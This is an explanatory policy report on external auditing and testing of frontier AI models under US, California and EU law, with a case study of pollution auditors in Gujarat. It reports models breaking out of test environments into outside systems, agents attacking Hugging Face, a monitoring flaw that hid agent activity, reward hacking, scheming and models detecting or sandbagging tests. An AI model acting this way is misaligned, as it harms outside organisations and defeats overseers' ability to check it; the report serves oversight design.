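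Private and public testing can be combined. King supports private IVOs but wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so it can supply test methods that both government and industry respect. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029. CAISI's director would also have licensed and overseen the IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act gives licensing to the new Under Secretary instead. This keeps CAISI, a measurement body, from becoming a regulator, but the Under Secretary will need its expertise, or an equivalent, to recognise a bad test plan.

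### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

Outside reviewers can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, or they can judge whether the framework is good enough. Both are often called audits, but they require different evidence and skills.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that experts will spend 200 hours trying to get weapons advice out of each new model, and that the company will not release a model if any of them succeeds. A compliance auditor would read the logs, interview staff and confirm that the experts spent the 200 hours and that no manager overrode the result. Someone assessing the framework's adequacy would have to decide whether 200 hours is enough, whether the experts were skilled enough and whether the company should have looked for other dangers.

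King compares the difference to a professor marking an essay. The professor can see at a glance whether the student answered the question, but needs much longer to decide whether the argument is sound.

Compliance audits are easier to do and to defend. A skipped test leaves a gap in the records, so two auditors will usually agree that the developer broke its promise. But these audits can reward developers for promising less. A company that promises 20 hours of expert testing can comply more easily than one that promises 200, yet both get the same clean report if they do what they promised.

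The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The regulations would have to address at least the topics listed in the bill, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and incident response. They could still address those topics poorly, so much would depend on how demanding the Under Secretary chose to be.

An adequacy assessment directly examines the developer's choices, but it depends on uncertain estimates of risk. A developer will therefore have more grounds to dispute a finding of "inadequate" than a finding that it skipped a promised test.

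Under the Great American AI Act, the same IVOs would have verified twice a year that large developers were complying with the law and assessed whether the developers' frameworks were adequate, according to DLA Piper. The FRONTIER Act separates these two jobs by company size.

### The FRONTIER Act's size tiers

The July text sorts developers into three tiers. It counts a company's affiliates together with it and looks at the preceding 36 months.

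| Tier | Who is in it | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above the computing threshold | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Annual compliance audit by a competent third party, which needs no licence |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | The same annual audit, plus an IVO's adequacy assessment at least every six months |

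Even developers in the bottom tier would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. The tiers are meant to match scrutiny to risk, and King praises them for sparing smaller companies. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A company would count as very large only if it met both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research venture that had spent well over $10 billion but had no sales would not qualify. King calls this a loophole and would include any company that met either threshold.

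The gap is wider than he suggests, because a venture with no revenue would also not count as large. It would therefore avoid both the compliance audit and the IVO, however much it spent and however capable its model was. A pure research company might remain exempt from both until it began selling access to its most dangerous model.

King also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation, the model might fall outside the law. He suggests letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold too, and covering any model that scores high enough on designated tests of dangerous capability, regardless of how much computation went into it.

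The first adequacy assessment report might also not arrive until two years after enactment, even if Commerce licensed a suitable IVO on the day it finished the licensing rules. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write those rules. Very large developers would have a year from the first suitable IVO's licence to retain one, and the IVO would then have up to six months to submit its report. At the rate frontier models changed in 2026, a developer could have replaced its models several times before that report arrived.

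### What the laws require in late 2026

The table covers the main laws, proposals and voluntary commitments.

| Measure | Status | Who has to test or audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer, which must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; IVO criteria due by January 2028 | Nobody; it creates a voluntary IVO designation |
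| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from January 2029 | Nobody; it regulates people who carry out audits |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | The developer; no outside audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | An independent third party, every year |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | The developer, if its model poses systemic risk; the AI Office may also test |
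| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The developer and, with exceptions, independent outside evaluators |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | An external auditor, alongside the company's internal controls |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | A third party for large developers, plus an IVO for very large ones |

Illinois is the exception among the states because its law requires an independent audit, which IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies as the main difference from the similar laws in California and New York. Illinois developers will not face an audit until 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might prevent the audits, since Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the state laws the bill is meant to limit. Trahan's November update may leave those laws in place.

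California has started to regulate AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. A company might choose to be audited for legal protection, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider a properly conducted audit as evidence, though not as conclusive proof.

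AB 1405, in contrast, is compulsory for auditors. From 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. The law covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so these audits mainly check compliance. SB 813's IVOs must show that they can assess an AI system's risks, which is closer to judging adequacy.

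In September, Newsom brought some of these dates forward. He ordered the agency to publish the IVO criteria by May 2027 and to complete key work on the auditor registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Virginia has also legislated on IVOs. Its governor approved a framework bill in April, which FastDemocracy lists as *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

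Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate it and document attempts to make it misbehave. The Act presumes that a model has such risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It does not require an outside evaluator for every model, but the code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, calls for independent external evaluations. A signatory can skip these if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

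The White House accord also provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a committee of the company's board, AP reported when the companies signed it. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that signed it could drop its auditor without breaking the law.

### What California's expert group recommended

Newsom's September order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws. The result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). The experts included Hadfield, whose proposal for regulatory markets inspired the IVO model.

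The report's proposal would make California's voluntary system compulsory. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn them into test procedures. The IVOs would have enough access to the major developers' models to assess those developers continuously, and would give state regulators their unredacted findings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the testing as covering training, development and deployment, so it would start well before a model's release.

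This gives the government more control over the pass mark than the FRONTIER Act does. Under the federal bill, IVOs would propose their own measures for Commerce to approve. In California, the state would write the standards first, and the IVOs would decide how to test for them. Two IVOs might still use different tests, but they would have less freedom to disagree about what a developer had to achieve. However, the state would need to keep its standards up to date, which is the burden that regulatory markets were meant to reduce.

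The group also recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting AI companies hire them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports this recommendation and notes that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Companies would apparently still pay the auditors, since the group also proposes a surcharge on those fees to help fund a public computing service.

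If the state assigned the work, IVOs would compete for the state's approval instead of developers', and a strict IVO would not lose business by failing a client. This departs from the original regulatory market, in which each firm chooses its regulator, but it probably suits frontier AI better. Letting clients choose can improve a service when they want it done well, but a developer under assessment may only want to pass. The state would still have to judge which IVOs were doing good work, for the same reason that Commerce would.

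Other recommendations include the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and to limit the use of AI to develop more AI. According to CalMatters, Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation but did not endorse every proposal.

None of this is law. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, expects California to act faster than Congress because its governor and legislature broadly agree, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, has promised to move quickly. In his statement on the report, he singled out incident reporting and shutdown authority, but he has not made clear whether compulsory outside testing will get the same priority.

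## What makes an outside test reliable?

Compulsory testing will achieve little unless testers have enough access to find problems, enough independence to report them, and enough skill to run the tests properly.

### What a tester can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outsiders who tested frontier models at the end of 2025 had the same access as ordinary users: they sent requests and read the answers. If such a tester asks for help with a pathogen and gets a refusal, the model may lack the knowledge, it may have learned to refuse, or a filter may have blocked its answer. The tester can't tell which unless the developer switches the filter off. The tester also has to look beyond the public product to find out whether the company runs an unfiltered copy for its own staff.

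Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors can establish | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the paperwork |
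| 2. Moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | A partial view of the model's internals; logs and decision records; staff from several departments | Careless practice; cherry-picked results; whether the tested model is the one in use | Problems in anything they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | The internals of every model; training data; all relevant staff and safety-related messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
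| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; surprise inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the first two levels, auditors can find mistakes but mostly have to assume the company is not lying to them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. They think the top two levels are unachievable for now. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they openly describe what audits miss.

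A first-level auditor might truthfully report that a model gave no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack during three weeks of testing. That finding covers one system and is not enough to conclude that the developer keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, because the danger may come from another model or from weak security around the weights. A company can protect its public service well and still store the weights where a thief could copy them and run them without filters.

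An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge the developer's whole approach to catastrophic risk, including its internal use of models, so it would need at least second-level access. The July text, as introduced in the U.S. House, would probably provide that, because it entitles an IVO to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. A developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the access clause does not mention weights, so a developer and its IVO could disagree about whether an assessment requires them.

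### Testers inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside testers usually work in the developer's offices, with roughly the same access as an employee doing similar work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that some risks are very hard to assess any other way. Developers increasingly use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to write code and run experiments. The danger from an agent depends on which systems it can reach, what software monitors it and whether anyone responds to an alarm. A developer could build a copy of these systems for a remote tester, but the real ones change so often that the copy would soon be out of date.

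METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's agents. The tester found, among other flaws, that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR judged that this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Questioning the finished model would not have revealed it, because the fault was in the software around the model.

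The second assessment, in July and August, shows that working on site does not guarantee access. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

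Embedded testers could also examine the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then become invisible. A tester who sees only the finished model might miss it.

These arguments are plausible, but the practical evidence for them is two short visits by invitation. The Anthropic visit is good evidence that inside access can expose faults that outside testing would miss. Neither visit can show how often that would happen, or how a developer would treat testers it had not invited.

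### Protecting trade secrets

Giving testers deeper access exposes more information that a competitor or spy would want. Remote testing requires the developer to send passwords or other credentials over the internet, and a thief who got them from a careless tester might be able to copy the model's weights. On-site testing reduces this risk, but visitors can overhear conversations and see things unrelated to their assignment.

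Other fields have decades of experience giving outsiders controlled access to confidential material. In American patent cases, one side's experts may read the other side's source code only on a secured computer. They may not copy it, and each inspection is logged. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not alter them. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI, including company-owned laptops, confidentiality agreements, checks on any material that leaves the building, and a waiting period before a tester can join a competitor.

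Confidentiality rules can also keep unfavourable results from the public. Charnock and colleagues mention the option of a clause that lets a developer withdraw before the testers publish. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress an unfavourable report, so outsiders would tend to see only the good ones. They recommend stricter terms, under which testers would control the text of their reports, the developer could remove only sensitive information, and the testers would state whether the removals affected their conclusions.

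The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by sending the full report to the government. An IVO's assessment would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the developer could redact the public copy to protect trade secrets or security. If a federal or state official thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. Security rules a developer imposed on its IVO would have to be "narrowly tailored".

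### The Gujarat experiment

A tester who finds a problem may have reasons not to report it. The best evidence on how to change this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, certain polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, at an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) a year. At most plants, that was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

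Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

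- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

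Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants in the old system to check how truthful the ordinary audits were. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% of the plants exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

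Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit in the old system and about 5% in the new one. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the reform did not work just by attracting more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the control plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few control plants with extremely high readings inflated the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect was about half as large.

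The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, but many of them stayed above the legal limit, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

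In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software to pick them, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network. J-PAL reports a 28% fall in emissions for air and water pollutants combined, which obscures how much weaker the evidence was for air. The new rules also require someone to double-check auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

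The researchers tested the four changes together, so they could not determine how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also explain why the changes depend on each other. For instance, if plants can still choose their auditors, re-checks alone are a weak incentive because an auditor known to be lenient can still get rehired more easily.

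### Incentives for AI testers

Under both California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, the company being assessed chooses and pays its IVO, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, so a company cannot make payment conditional on passing, but it can still hire a more lenient IVO the next year. The market rate that SB 813 allows can also be too low. In Gujarat, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly. An AI company that wanted only a certificate would likewise have little reason to pay $1 million for a second-level audit if a cheaper IVO offered a shallow one.

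The FRONTIER Act bans result-based fees for the annual compliance auditor but not for the IVO, whose assessment matters more. The Under Secretary could extend the ban to IVOs, since the bill calls for regulations on conflicts of interest and requires IVOs to show their independence from the AI industry. Even then, IVOs would depend on that industry for their fees. Brundage and colleagues accept payment by the company at their lower levels, but at the third level they require the money to come from elsewhere.

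The bill relies mainly on the threat of an IVO losing its licence if models it verified prove too risky. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certification for false reports, but that threat did not keep them honest.

Suppose an IVO has two clients, each paying $1 million a year, and a harsh report carries a 1 in 10 chance of losing one of them, so its expected cost is $100,000 in annual fees. If a lenient report carries a 1 in 100 chance of losing the licence, and with it both clients, its expected cost is $20,000. Leniency is cheaper for the IVO until the chance of losing the licence exceeds 1 in 20. Random re-checks could raise the chance above that level. The Under Secretary could order re-checks, but the bill sets no minimum number and does not require random selection.

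An IVO would also face little risk from lawsuits. It would be immune from suits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost only property could not sue the IVO at all. Some protection is reasonable, because a testing firm with a few million dollars in revenue could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and qualified groups might refuse the work without it. But the bill would also protect an IVO that was merely careless. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection only for auditors who follow established best practices, whereas the bill requires only that the IVO held a licence at the time of the assessment.

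Lawmakers could not simply copy the Gujarat reforms for AI. Re-checks worked well in Gujarat because a second engineer could measure the same chimney in the same way. A second AI tester can likewise repeat a set of virology questions or confirm that a company followed its release procedure. But if two independent verification organizations (IVOs) disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, no instrument can settle the matter, and a bonus for accuracy might only reward agreement with whoever does the re-check.

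Random assignment would transfer more easily, and California's expert group has suggested that the state consider assigning auditors. Random assignment would also help with embedded testers, who would share an office with the people they assess. Psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are closely involved with a client. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome at least part of that bias.

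### When the test causes the harm

Even an independent tester with full access can do damage by running a test badly. To measure a model's hacking ability, testers typically ask it to break into mock computers on a closed network. If they mistakenly leave a route to the internet, the model may attack real computers instead.

Several times in 2026, errors in test setups let AI models break into outside organisations' systems. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models got online through misconfigured test environments and broke into the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic did not notice at first. In August, news reports described a similar error at Meta, where a model under test compromised another company's systems.

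Anthropic and Meta have far more money and security staff than a new testing firm is likely to have, so licensed IVOs may make the same mistake. An applicant for an IVO licence would have to describe its methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications. The bill does not specifically require the applicant to explain how it would contain a dangerous model during a test, although the Under Secretary could add this requirement by regulation. The immunity clause would probably not protect an IVO after an incident on the scale of those in 2026, because it covers only catastrophes.

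A competent tester also has to know when a test is too weak. Charnock and colleagues describe a version of Anthropic's Opus model that tended to chase high scores at the expense of the intended task. It was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, yet Anthropic's automated tests had not identified it as severely misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend). An outsider who re-ran those tests could have confirmed that Anthropic reported the results honestly, but would have missed the same problem. Re-checks like those used in Gujarat catch false reporting, but a tester must be able to design a better test to find flaws in the existing one.

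### Too few testers

Few organisations can do this work. METR took part in both of the embedded assessments so far, and sent one person to the first. Charnock and colleagues warn that to do more of these assessments, testing groups may have to take staff away from research and pre-release testing. A thorough audit also requires expertise in AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance, and some risks require expertise in biology. Brundage and colleagues expect testing groups to form teams or hire subcontractors to cover these fields. The FRONTIER Act would allow this, but would hold the IVO responsible for the whole assessment.

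If six developers each had two assessments a year, and each took ten people three months, the work would occupy only 30 specialists full time. But Illinois audits, European evaluations and the developers' own safety teams would compete for the same people.

Rules on independence make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. In American banking, certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. A similar rule for AI would reduce auditors' temptation to go easy on a future employer. If the rule also covered people leaving developers, it would keep many of those who know the systems best out of auditing, at least temporarily.

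Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation scheme so that clients and regulators can recognise competent testers. The scheme might attract more people to the field, but training them would take time. The shortage of testers could also delay the FRONTIER Act, because the duty to hire an IVO would never begin if no qualified organisation applied for a licence.

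## Does a passing result hold once the model is in use?

Volkswagen's diesel cars met the US emissions limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. Their onboard computers apparently detected the laboratory's monitoring equipment and kept emissions down during the test. In ordinary driving, the cars seem to have emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as everyone had assumed from the legal limit. Regulators found out years later, and only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road. Coglianese describes the case in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review.

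US law already banned such "defeat devices", and regulators had seen a similar case in the 1990s. Makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after a while on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix in a way that made the engines more responsive and raised emissions. The manufacturers denied having installed defeat devices and eventually settled out of court. Coglianese concludes that an outcome-based rule can only be as good as the regulator's ability to monitor the outcome, so regulators have to plan how they will keep measuring it once firms start to use the freedom the rule gives them.

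An AI model can also behave worse in use than it did in testing, even if nobody cheats. The developer may have trained it on material too close to the test, the model may respond differently when its input resembles a test, or the developer may change the system after testing.

### Training to the test

A developer that trains its model on known test questions is "teaching to the test", in Coglianese's phrase. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the dangerous requests on a published list, but only 90% of new requests of the same kind. It fails ten times as often on the new requests, and that higher failure rate is the better guide to how the model will behave in public use.

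A developer can also do this by accident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for succeeding. A model trained this way may learn to get high scores by whatever means work, which would make its scores a poor measure of its skill.

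The usual remedy is to test with questions the developer has never seen. But a developer that hosts its own model can read every request, so a question may stop being secret the first time a tester uses it. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new questions, and in a field like virology only a few experts can write them.

### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Test scenarios often look artificial, with invented companies and conveniently placed files. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, it will look safer in tests than it is in use. In a test for dangerous abilities, where a low score is a pass, it could also look safer than it is by deliberately performing badly.

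The error depends on the share of tests the model recognises. Suppose it always refuses dangerous requests that it recognises as tests, but fails to refuse other dangerous requests at a rate *p*. If it recognises a share *r* of the test requests, testers will measure a failure rate of (1 − *r*) × *p*. When *r* is 50%, the measured rate is half the real one. When *r* is 97.5%, the measured rate is one-fortieth of the real one, the same ratio as at Volkswagen.

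Running more trials does not solve the problem of a model recognising when it is being tested. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the measured failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. But if the model recognised 97.5% of those trials as tests, only the other 750 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its real failure rate is about 1 in 250.

Testers rarely know *r*, and the evidence on it is hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scored 3,000 answers from each of six open-weight models to prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. Depending on the model, 93.9% to 99.8% of the answers showed no awareness of a test. Most of the rest were weak or ambiguous cases, and no more than 0.2% of any model's answers clearly mentioned a test or adapted to one.

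These rates count only the cases where a model wrote down that it had recognised a test, so they are best read as minimums. The six models are also fairly small, and a frontier model is probably better at spotting a test. Joe Needham and four colleagues reached a less comforting conclusion in a 2025 paper, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, which is cited in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring evaluation awareness in frontier models. The two findings are compatible, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

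Awareness can also change during training. In one of the smaller models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the share of answers showing some sign of it rose from about 0.5% before fine-tuning to 3.7% after the first round. A tester who found little awareness in an early version could not assume the finished model would also show little.

Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real requests. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also check those for signs that it has recognised a test. Neither method would prove that the model behaves the same way outside tests.

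### Changes after the test

Testers examine a model together with its setup at the time, including its system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see), its filters, and its tools, such as a web browser. The developer can change all of these without changing the weights. A model that could only describe a cyberattack during testing might be able to carry one out after the developer gives it a browser and a command line. If a filter blocks too many harmless biology questions, the developer may loosen it when customers complain.

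The weights can change as well. A developer may update a model but keep its name, and a company that hosts someone else's model may quietly serve a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a host may also make a substitution innocently, by sending requests to another version when one is overloaded, and that the other version may have been fine-tuned differently.

Some changes, such as a new filter that closes a gap, make a system safer. But nobody can tell from an old test result whether a later change made the system more or less safe.

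### Checking the public service

Testing the public service without warning is the closest equivalent to the Volkswagen road test. A tester opens an ordinary account, pays the ordinary price and mixes test requests with everyday ones. The developer then cannot prepare a special version for the test, and the answers reflect the filters, tools and instructions that customers get.

Test requests have to look like ordinary ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot unusual audit questions and send them to the model it claims to serve, while sending other users' requests to a different model. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way. Unannounced tests can also miss dangers that appear only in accounts with special permissions, and a model may detect the test questions even if the company does not.

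Assessors can also check that the model in use is the one that passed. An assessor inside the company can do this fairly simply by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested with that of the files on the servers. A match rules out a silent update to the weights, but not new tools, prompts or filters, which are not part of the weights.

An assessor testing a model from outside sees only its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a method based on how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A harmless change of settings tends to make all the answers more or less surprising together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write under any setting. In tests on two open-weight models, the method raised a false alarm at honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. When a service sent 10% of requests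 to a different model, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

This method is useful for customers who want the model they paid for, but less useful for safety. At a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, an assessor who ran it weekly would wrongly accuse an honest company three or four times a year. The method also treats a different default system prompt as legitimate, although a new system prompt could weaken a model's refusals. For a closed model, the assessor would probably need the developer's help to calculate how surprising an answer was.

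*KBF* (2026) compares a suspect reseller with the developer's official service. It uses questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, chosen because the real model answers them consistently and, where possible, differently from a cheaper one. In simulations, it caught 95% of resellers that swapped the model for as little as 15% of their traffic. But the official service is the reference, so the reference changes if the developer changes its own model. An assessor could avoid this by saving answers from the version that passed.

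Assessors can also sample real conversations, which shows them uses that no tester thought of. Random samples are a poor way to find rare misuse, though. If 1 in 100,000 conversations is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing any. Companies therefore use software to pick out suspicious conversations, but reviewers may never see kinds of misuse the software was not built to find.

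### Use inside the company, and copies outside it

None of these checks covers a model that only the developer's staff can use. The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs assess internal use. It would also require large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepts. California's SB 53 also requires internal-use summaries on a recurring basis, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The quality of both kinds of summary depends on the developer's own assessment.

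Copies on other people's machines are harder still to monitor. When someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer gets no record of what they ask it and cannot see whether they have removed its safeguards. Testers can try to misuse their own copy to find out what people could do with the model, but this doesn't show how people are using it. The first sign of misuse may be a report from a victim, who may not know which model was involved.

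Whistleblowers can reveal what the company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 protects them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no section protecting whistleblowers. It would let any member of the public, including employees, report an incident confidentially, but employees would have to rely on other laws if the company retaliated. The Under Secretary would have to review every incident report from a developer, but could ignore one from the public. Employees can also report only what they see, which doesn't include what happens to a copy of the model on a stranger's computer.

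### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

Under the bill, an IVO would report its assessment at least every six months, or more often if it judged that the risks required it. If it decided between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the government and the developer.

Suppose an IVO submits a favourable report on 1 March. On 10 March, the developer gives the model a new tool that makes the report's finding wrong, and the IVO discovers this on 1 June.

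| Date | What happens, or the deadline for it |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO submits its favourable report |
| 10 March | The developer adds the tool |
| 1 June | The IVO decides that its finding no longer holds |
| 8 June | Supplemental report to the government and the developer |
| 15 June | Developer tells the IVO how it will fix the problem |
| 22 June | IVO gives its opinion on the developer's plan |
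| 29 June | Developer sends the government its response and the IVO's opinion |
| 1 September | Next regular report |

The seven-day deadline runs from the IVO's decision, not from the change to the model. In this example, people use the altered model for almost 12 weeks before the seven days begin. If the IVO noticed nothing until its next regular report, that period could be nearly six months.

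How quickly an IVO notices a change to a model would depend partly on the developer. The bill calls for "ongoing assessment" and entitles the IVO to the information it needs for monitoring, but only on request. It does not expressly require the developer to tell its IVO about a change. The developer would have to publish a report when it deployed a new model or a "substantial modification". Which changes count as substantial matters a great deal, because smaller ones might go unannounced.

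Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside assessors work inside frontier companies continuously and publish detailed findings at least once a quarter. They also recommend targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes, and list unannounced visits as an option. Continuous access would shorten the wait before 1 June, which makes up most of the delay in the example.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check that a developer had fixed a problem or to investigate a serious incident. The bill sets no deadline for completing one.

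Incident reports have the shortest deadline. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that the incident had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

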